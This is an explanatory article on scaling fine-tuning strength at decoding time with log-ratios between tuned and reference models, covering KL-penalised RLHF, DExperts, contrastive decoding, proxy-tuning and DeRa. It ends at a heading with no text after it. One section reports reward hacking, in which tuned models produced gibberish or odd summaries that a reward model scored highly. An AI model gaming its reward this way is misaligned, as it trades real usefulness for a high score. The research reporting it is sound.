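# Scaling alignment strength at decoding time with log-ratios

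## Tuned models, reference models and the penalty between them

Scaling alignment strength at decoding time weakens or strengthens the effects of a language model's fine-tuning while the model generates text, with no further training. It uses two versions of the model: the reference model, from before that fine-tuning, and the tuned model, from after it. At each step, both versions score every word that could come next, and the technique multiplies the difference between their scores by a coefficient, λ. The reason to expect sensible results comes from theory that researchers had worked out by 2022 to understand how training on human preferences changes a model, and what the customary penalty for drifting away from the reference model does.

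### From scores to responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in some of the early experiments, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. Decoding means drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

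The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in view. Such products soon become tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, and the log-probability of a response is then a plain sum over its tokens. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the reference model:

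$$\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) = \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The log-ratio of a response is positive if tuning made the response more likely and negative if tuning made it less likely. Each token also has a log-ratio, and these add up to the log-ratio of the response.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

After pretraining on a large body of text, a model continues whatever text it gets, so it may not answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations from its labellers, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes.

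Preference tuning usually comes next. Labellers look at two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best, which takes less work than writing one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a number r(x,y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned one.

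Trainers do not maximise the reward alone. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

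$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the tuned model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. A response that the tuned model gives often and the reference model almost never gives adds a great deal to the divergence, while a response that the tuned model has dropped adds little. The KL penalty strength, β, determines how heavily the divergence counts against reward. At β = 0.1, ten nats of divergence (the unit for natural logarithms) cancel one unit of reward.

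In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) implemented the penalty by subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward of each response. They gave three reasons for it. First, it keeps the model's output varied. Second, it keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Third, labellers in the style tasks judged only style, so the penalty was needed to keep responses coherent and on topic.

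### What too weak or too strong a penalty does

If β is very large, the tuned model barely differs from the reference model, so the preference data have little effect. Very small values of β cause more striking failures.

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a classifier that scored text for positive sentiment, and asked the model to continue excerpts from novels. With no penalty, the model produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" for one excerpt after another, which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. When they added a bonus for varied output, the model produced different gibberish.

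Reward hacking is scoring high on the training reward while getting worse at what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper proves that if every possible randomised behaviour is open to the model, a stand-in that is not equivalent to the true reward can meet this condition only when one of the two rewards is constant. We should therefore expect nearly any learned reward to be hackable somewhere, and the practical question is how far a model can move before it starts hacking the reward.

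Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured this for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a series of models at different values of β against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved under light optimisation. As β fell further they got worse, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. At a divergence of 250, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued in the same style. It kept the gist of the post, but in odd wording that the reward model scored highly.

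A penalty cannot correct a reward that scores ordinary text wrongly, though. In their summarisation work, Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty, at β = 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles, but their models still copied whole sentences from the source 71% and 98% of the time. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, probably because copying is quick to check and rarely false. Copied text is fluent and the reference model already did some copying, so the penalty did little to discourage it. In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. By the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing coherent but sexually explicit text after every prompt.

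Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As the tuned model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell, along a curve that fits a simple formula in the square root of the KL divergence. When they varied β, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty only made it stop sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, choosing β mostly means choosing how far the model moves, and a stronger penalty does not make moving a given distance any safer.

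### The best possible tuned model

The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt x and suppose that π may be any probability distribution over responses, not only one that a given network can represent. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, both terms fit under one average, and the task is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

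Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and r/β can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r/β):

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}\right]$$

The expression now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that and leaves behind a term −log Z(x), which does not depend on π. What remains is the divergence between π and the repaired denominator. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of π is the repaired denominator itself:

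$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward over β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaling constant is Z(x), the partition function, which depends on the prompt but not on the response. Nobody can compute it for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. For 24 tokens of GPT-2 output, that sum already has more than 10<sup>112</sup> terms.

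The formula only reweights the reference model's responses. If the reference model gives one response a probability of one in a million and another a probability close to one, the first needs an r/β about 14 higher to become as likely as the second. As β grows, the exponential factor approaches one for every response, so the tuned model approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even with a perfect reward, a model tuned without the penalty would collapse to its single best response.

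Suppose someone asks how to keep cut apples from browning, and only three answers exist. The reward model likes enthusiasm a little too much.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Apples are a popular fruit." | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B. "Toss them in lemon juice." | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C. "Great question! Yours will stay fresh for months!" | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

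For β = 1, the three weights are 0.60 × 1, 0.30 × 2.72 and 0.10 × 7.39. They sum to Z = 2.15, and dividing each weight by Z gives the fourth column. For β = 0.5, the rewards count double, so the last weight becomes 0.10 × 54.6 and Z rises to 8.28. The average reward rises from 0.50 under the reference model to 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5, while the divergence rises from 0 to 0.30 and then 1.06 nats. Only answer B is useful to the person asking, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38, then falls to 0.27, following the same pattern as the Reddit summaries.

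### The reward inside the tuned model

Taking logarithms of the formula and moving the reference model to the left-hand side gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

We can compute the left-hand side for any response using only the two models. The right-hand side is the reward, divided by β and shifted by a constant. Anyone with both the tuned model and the reference model can therefore recover the reward, up to that constant.

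The constant log Z(x) affects how log-ratios should be interpreted. In the example, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 at β = 1, and −2.11, −0.11 and 1.89 at β = 0.5. B's log-ratio is negative at β = 0.5 even though its reward is twice the reference model's average. Since log Z(x) also changes from prompt to prompt, a log-ratio gives little information on its own, and only differences between responses to the same prompt recover differences in reward.

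The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train directly on labellers' choices, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Their method (DPO) therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It is still not immune to reward hacking, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO.

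Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal tuned model as the posterior. On that reading, retraining and changing the decoding procedure are two ways to reach the posterior.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, observe that the argument also works in reverse. If the reward is defined as β times a fine-tuned model's log-ratio, that model is the exact optimum for the reward, however it was trained. This is true by construction, so it applies widely, but it is also rather weak because it does not show that the implied reward resembles anything the trainers intended.

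A real training run doesn't land exactly on π* either. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in the sentiment experiment, where they knew the reward, by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the number in their main experiments, the tuned model's reward was clearly below the optimum at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence.

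Finding a good β by trial takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning to train a single model of 6.7 billion parameters, and each further value of β requires another run. In the apple example, however, halving β exactly doubled the gaps between the log-ratios, so someone with only the reference model and the β = 1 model could compute the last column of the table by multiplying the log-ratios by λ = 2 and rescaling.

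## The first coefficients on differences between models, 2021 to early 2024

Researchers were scaling differences between models' logits by a coefficient some years before anyone connected that coefficient with the KL penalty. They wanted less toxic text, better long passages or closer attention to the prompt, and they chose the coefficient by trying several values. Few of the model pairs they used consisted of a tuned model and its own reference model.

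### Coefficients chosen by trial

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a pretrained model, GPT-2 Large, with two fine-tuned ones. They trained an "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of GPT-2, the expert and the anti-expert, the next-token probabilities are

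$$\text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

The coefficient α sets how strongly the expert and anti-expert steer GPT-2. If the expert's logit for a token is 1.5 higher than the anti-expert's, setting α = 2 adds 3 to GPT-2's logit for that token. This makes the token about 20 times as likely as before, relative to a token to which the expert and anti-expert assign equal logits.

They chose α = 2 after comparing toxicity and fluency at several values. With 25 continuations per harmless prompt, GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, and the steered model did so for 13%. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model (here the larger GPT-2 XL) gives the text a lower probability, rose from 25 to 32. Human raters found the two sets of continuations equally fluent, so any loss of fluency was modest at this strength.

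A negative α reverses the steering. With models trained on a few thousand positive and negative film reviews, α = 3.2 raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 94%, and α = −3.2 lowered it to 4%. Perplexity rose from 29 to about 46 in both cases. In a small sentence-rewriting trial, α = −3.5 turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment".

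In a variant that comes closer to scaling a log-ratio, Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with GPT-2, which gives logits of (1 + α)z − αz⁻. If GPT-2 is the reference model and the toxic model is the tuned one, this is extrapolation with a scaling coefficient λ of −2. The variant still cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 19%, but perplexity rose to 52 and the text became more repetitive.

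In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed that small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones. Their method therefore looks for text whose log-probability under a large model most exceeds its log-probability under a small one, considering only tokens that are reasonably likely under the large model. The formula has no multiplier in front of the difference, but it divides the small model's logits by a temperature. With GPT-2 they set this temperature to 0.5, which doubles the small model's weight. In stories by GPT-2 XL, the method scored 0.64 for coherence, measured as the similarity between the continuation and the prompt, against 0.46 for ordinary sampling from the large model. Its score for varied wording was lower, at 0.83 against 0.94.

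O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put an explicit coefficient into this method, in the same form as the DExperts variant without an expert. Their formula can be written as

$$z_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{small}})$$

where λ = 1 gives the large model alone. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using untuned LLaMA models and a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

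| Large model | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

A moderate λ helped at every size, but at λ = 2 the largest model did worse than it did alone. The gain also depended on the task. At λ = 1.5, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. The original method, which scores tokens by the difference alone, is the limit of this formula as λ goes to infinity.

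Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, needs only one model. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, ran a language model twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once without it, and combined the results for each possible token w:

$$\log p(w) + \gamma\,\left(\log p(w|c) - \log p(w)\right)$$

With γ = 0 the model ignores the prompt, with γ = 1 it behaves as usual, and a larger γ exaggerates the prompt's influence. On 164 programming tasks, γ = 1.1 raised a small code model's rate of solving a task on the first attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but lowered its rate of solving a task at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%. At γ = 2 the rates were 8.6% and 17.6%, both lower than at γ = 1. Guidance made the programs less varied, and the model never solved some tasks that it had occasionally solved without guidance.

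Sanchez and colleagues expected guidance to resemble instruction tuning, since both should make a model attend more to its prompt. But they found that the most likely next tokens of a guided Falcon model mostly did not overlap with those of its instruction-tuned version. Even if the arithmetic is the same, the effect depends on which two sets of scores go into the difference, so a coefficient that works for one pair is weak evidence of what will work for another.

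### The difference made by fine-tuning

In October 2023, Mitchell and colleagues introduced emulated fine-tuning, which uses the difference between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version. They write the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as the pretrained model's log-probabilities plus a "behavior delta", the log-ratio between the two models. As the previous section described, any such log-ratio can serve as a reward for which the fine-tuned model is the exact optimum. This justified adding a log-ratio in a way that earlier methods had not.

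Their main purpose was to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning. To do so, they added the log-ratio of a small model to the log-probabilities of a large one:

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{70B}} + \left(\log \pi^{\text{7B}} - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{7B}}\right)$$

The superscripts give the number of parameters, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities. In the paper's illustration, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places as answers but does not pick out the right city. The large pretrained model favours the right city over the wrong one, but also gives weight to his year of birth. Adding the small model's log-ratio lowers the year's score and changes the two cities' scores by about the same amount, so the large model's preference for the right city remains.

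Across three model families, combining a large pretrained model with a small model's log-ratio gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that came from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. The reverse combination, a small pretrained model with a large model's log-ratio, mostly improved helpfulness. Both combinations used the log-ratio unscaled.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

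One experiment in the same paper varies the weights on log-ratios. A model asked how to steal a neighbour's guitars can give a helpful answer or a harmless one. Ordinary fine-tuning fixes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in advance, but Mitchell and colleagues wanted to set it during decoding.

They used DPO to tune two copies of Llama-2-7B, one on the helpfulness part and the other on the harmlessness part of a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, known as Anthropic-HH. Each copy has a log-ratio against the original Llama-2-7B. They then sampled from

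$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + w \log\frac{\pi_{\text{help}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + (1-w) \log\frac{\pi_{\text{harmless}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

for several values of w between 0 and 1. The paper writes λ for this weight, but it is not the scaling coefficient, so w avoids confusion.

The test prompts also came from Anthropic-HH, and GPT-4 judged the responses. For helpfulness, it estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. For harmlessness, it rated how likely the response was to hurt the user or society. As w changed, the results traced a smooth curve from the harmless model to the helpful one. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reference model with the 70-billion-parameter one, while keeping the log-ratios from the small models, improved the whole curve. The paper compares GPT-4's judgments with human annotators' judgments only for factual errors, so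 this curve depends on GPT-4's ratings alone.

The experiment varied the mix of aims and kept the total weight at one. Suppose harmlessness tuning adds 3 to the log-probability of opening an answer with "Sorry", and helpfulness tuning subtracts 1. If w is the weight on helpfulness, the combined change is 3 at w = 0, 1 at w = 0.5 and −1 at w = 1. But if both kinds of tuning add 2 to a token's log-probability, the combined change is 2 at every w, and no value between 0 and 1 can halve or double it. The mixed model can still be closer to the reference model than either tuned model is, as a side effect of opposite changes cancelling. A smooth curve between two tuned models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of doubling the log-ratio of one of them.

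Mitchell and colleagues did not present their method as a way to adjust strength. They say that contrastive decoding scales the amateur model's log-probabilities by a small constant, and that their own interpretation removes the need for such a hyperparameter. When the models are the same size, a coefficient of one returns the fine-tuned model exactly, so the coefficient needs no adjusting if the aim is to emulate the original fine-tuning.

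Their formula nevertheless allows for scaling. They define the reward as the log-ratio itself, which amounts to setting the penalty strength to 1, but others can choose a different value. With a penalty strength of one half, the same reward counts double, as in the apple example, so the formula adds the log-ratio twice. In the mixing formula, weights of 2w and 2(1 − w) likewise double the strength while keeping the balance between the two rewards. The same algebra covers more than two rewards.

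In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) later wrote the penalty strength into the formula as a number that divides the reward. They too left it at 1, because their reward network could learn the right scale during training.

### An optional coefficient in proxy-tuning

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, January 2024) presented a method that Chijiwa and colleagues call essentially the same as emulated fine-tuning. Its first author, Alisa Liu, had also led the work on DExperts, and the method uses the DExperts formula with α = 1. Here the expert is a small tuned model and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, so the difference between their logits is the log-ratio of their probabilities, up to a constant that the softmax removes.

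Proxy-tuning was meant for large models that are too expensive to tune or whose weights are private. On standard benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that applying the log-ratio of Llama-2-7B-chat to the pretrained Llama-2-70B closed an average of 88% of the gap to the official 70B chat version, though results varied widely between benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, the proxy-tuned model scored 32.0%, compared with 9.6% for the pretrained model and 51.8% for the chat version. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a common misconception, it gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat version.

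The method originally required all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removed that restriction by combining predictions over bytes. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B steered by a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo2 models consistently beat both the unsteered Llama and the small tuned model.

Liu and colleagues left the coefficient out of their main experiments for simplicity. They then restored it, crediting *DExperts*, and varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Two classifiers based on GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The share of true answers kept rising as α increased, while the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4 and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that a little instruction tuning helps a model address the question, but too much makes it decline to answer. This would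 also explain part of the rise in truthfulness, since a refusal contains no false claims.

Only the small chat model received a system prompt telling it to be honest and not to share false information. The difference that α multiplied therefore included the effect of this prompt as well as the effect of tuning, so part of what the experiment scaled was closer to classifier-free guidance. The measurements show that α can trade one quality against another fairly smoothly, but not how much of the change came from strengthening the tuning.

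*ProxyThinker* (2025) later applied the same kind of coefficient to visual reasoning and varied α from 0.1 to 1.5. It found noticeable gains over the large untuned model for α from 0.1 to 1.0. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, accuracy on the MathVision benchmark was 39.2% at the default α of 0.5 and 40.3% at the best setting. As α approached 1.5, accuracy moved towards that of the small expert alone.

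In all these experiments the coefficient was set by trial and error, and a value of 2 did not correspond to any particular training run. A month after proxy-tuning, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applied the coefficient to the difference between a tuned model and its own reference model, and matched each value to a KL penalty strength in training.

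## The 2024 derivation and algorithm of decoding-time realignment

Suppose a developer has tuned a model at a penalty strength of β = 0.1 and wants to know how it would have turned out at 0.05. Training it again could require a lot of compute. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), puts the compute needed to replicate the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 70,000 GPU-hours or more, even for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, by Tianlin Liu, Shangmin Guo and colleagues, proves that if the tuned model is exactly optimal, it and the reference model together determine the optimal model at every other penalty strength, so no second run is necessary. The method based on this proof, DeRa, writes the new strength as β/λ, so going from 0.1 to 0.05 means setting λ = 2.

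### From one penalty strength to all of them

Write π\*<sub>β</sub> for the best possible tuned model at penalty strength β. The closed form from the first section is

$$\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Now replace β by β/λ. Dividing the reward by β/λ is the same as multiplying it by λ/β, and a factor of λ inside an exponential is the same as a power of λ outside it:

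$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left[\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)\right]^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\left[\exp\left(r(x,y')/\beta\right)\right]^{\lambda}}$$

This still contains the reward, which the person decoding may not have. But the closed form can be turned round to give exp(r/β) as Z(x) times the ratio of the tuned to the reference probability. Substituting that for the reward gives

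$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\,Z(x)\right]^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\,Z(x)\right]^{\lambda}}$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the same factor Z(x)<sup>λ</sup> appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum below it, and it cancels. Collecting the powers of π<sub>ref</sub> leaves

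$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y'|x)^{\lambda}}$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the reward, β or Z(x). Someone who downloads a tuned model and its reference model can therefore use the formula without having the reward model or knowing the penalty strength. Setting λ = 2 halves the penalty strength, regardless of its original value.

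At λ = 2, the formula squares each tuned probability and divides the result by the reference probability. Applying this to the β = 1 column gives 0.13, 0.48 and 1.18 for the three apple answers. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the values in the β = 0.5 column.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the closed form in logarithms as log π = log π<sub>ref</sub> + r/β + c, where c is the same for all responses. Apart from that constant, every optimal model lies on a straight line that starts at the reference model and runs in the direction of the reward, at a distance of 1/β from the start. The reference model (λ = 0, where the penalty is infinite) and the tuned model (λ = 1) are two points on this line, so together they determine it. In terms of probabilities, the line becomes a curve through the same two models.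 Values of λ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the models, and values above 1 extrapolate to a weaker penalty than the tuned model had in training.

Any two distinct points on the curve are enough to determine the rest. A developer who had lost the reference model but kept optimal models trained at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 could recover it by squaring the probabilities of the β = 0.2 model, dividing by those of the β = 0.1 model and rescaling. A negative λ extends the curve past the reference model. The exponential then gives more weight to responses with low rewards, so the result is the optimal model for the reward with its sign reversed, at penalty strength β/|λ|.

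Statisticians call such a curve an exponential family. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007. The paper remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training runs only approach it, so a tuned model's log-ratio includes training errors. Multiplying the log-ratio by λ also multiplies these errors, while retraining would start again from the original reward and introduce its own errors.

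The derivation also depends on the penalty being a KL divergence. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a wider family of penalties, the f-divergences, many of which also have closed-form solutions. In those solutions, the prompt's constant is added inside a function that need not be an exponential, so it generally does not factor out and cancel. If a model was trained with a penalty other than KL, there is no reason to expect that multiplying the log-ratio by λ gives the optimum at β/λ.

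### The formula for the next token

Like Z(x), the sum in the denominator is impossible to compute for a real model. DeRa instead applies the same formula to the next token v, given the prompt and the tokens so far:

$$\hat{\pi}(v|x,y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\;\pi(v|x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}}{\sum_{u} \pi_{\text{ref}}(u|x,y_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\;\pi(u|x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}}$$

Here π is the tuned model as trained, and the sum has only one term per vocabulary token. Multiplying these next-token probabilities together doesn't in general give the whole-response formula. The next section explains why.

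The next-token formula has a simpler form in logits. Let h<sub>ref</sub> and h<sub>tuned</sub> be the two models' logits at this step, and let S<sub>ref</sub> and S<sub>tuned</sub> be the sums of their exponentials over the vocabulary. By the definition of softmax, π<sub>ref</sub>(v) = exp(h<sub>ref</sub>(v))/S<sub>ref</sub>, and likewise for the tuned model. The numerator is then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi(v)^{\lambda} = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda\,h_{\text{tuned}}(v) + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}(v)\right)}{S_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;S_{\text{tuned}}^{\,\lambda}}$$

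The denominator on the right is the same for every token, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. What remains is an exponential divided by the sum of such exponentials, which is a softmax:

$$\hat{\pi} = \text{softmax}\left[\lambda\,h_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The bracket can also be written as h<sub>ref</sub> + λ(h<sub>tuned</sub> − h<sub>ref</sub>), which is the arithmetic that O'Brien and Lewis had used with a small and a large model. (Readers of the original paper should know that it gives the penalty strength at λ = 1 as 1, a slip for β.)

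To generate a response, DeRa repeats these steps:

1. Give both models the prompt and the response so far.
2. Run each model once to obtain h<sub>ref</sub> and h<sub>tuned</sub>.
3. Combine the logits with the chosen λ and apply the softmax.
4. Draw one token from the resulting probabilities and add it to the response.
5. Stop if it is the end-of-text token, and otherwise return to the first step.

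Both models condition on the same partial response, so the reference model often scores continuations of text that it would have been unlikely to generate. The models must share a vocabulary, as in the original form of proxy-tuning. The algorithm allows λ to vary between users and prompts.

The reference model can also be the pretrained model from before supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio then contains the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Because λ scales them together, β/λ no longer describes a change to the preference-tuning penalty alone.

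### An example with three tokens

For example, a three-token vocabulary might have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and tuned probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The log-ratios are then −0.92, 0 and 0.92. At λ = 2, the formula gives weights of 0.2²/0.5 = 0.08, 0.3²/0.3 = 0.30 and 0.5²/0.2 = 1.25. Dividing these by their sum, 1.63, gives the probabilities in the fourth row of the table.

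| λ | First token | Middle token | Last token | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 19.84 |

Extrapolation can almost eliminate a token whose probability tuning did not change. The middle token's log-ratio is zero, so its weight stays at 0.30 for every λ. Its probability still falls to 0.18 at λ = 2 and to 0.02 at λ = 5, because the last token's weight grows and the probabilities have to sum to one.

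Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work out the rate of change for an equivalent formula. In the notation used here, as λ increases, the log-probability of a token changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\hat{\pi}(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} - \text{average log-ratio under } \hat{\pi}$$

As λ increases, a token gains probability only while its log-ratio is above the current average. In the example, the average is −0.27 at λ = 0, zero at λ = 0.5, 0.27 at λ = 1 and 0.66 at λ = 2. The middle token, whose log-ratio is zero, therefore gains a little probability up to λ = 0.5 and loses it after that. Since the average keeps rising with λ, even tokens that tuning made more likely start to lose probability once the average passes their log-ratio. As λ goes to infinity, all the probability goes to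 the token with the highest log-ratio, however unlikely it was under the reference model.

### How the coefficient differs from temperature

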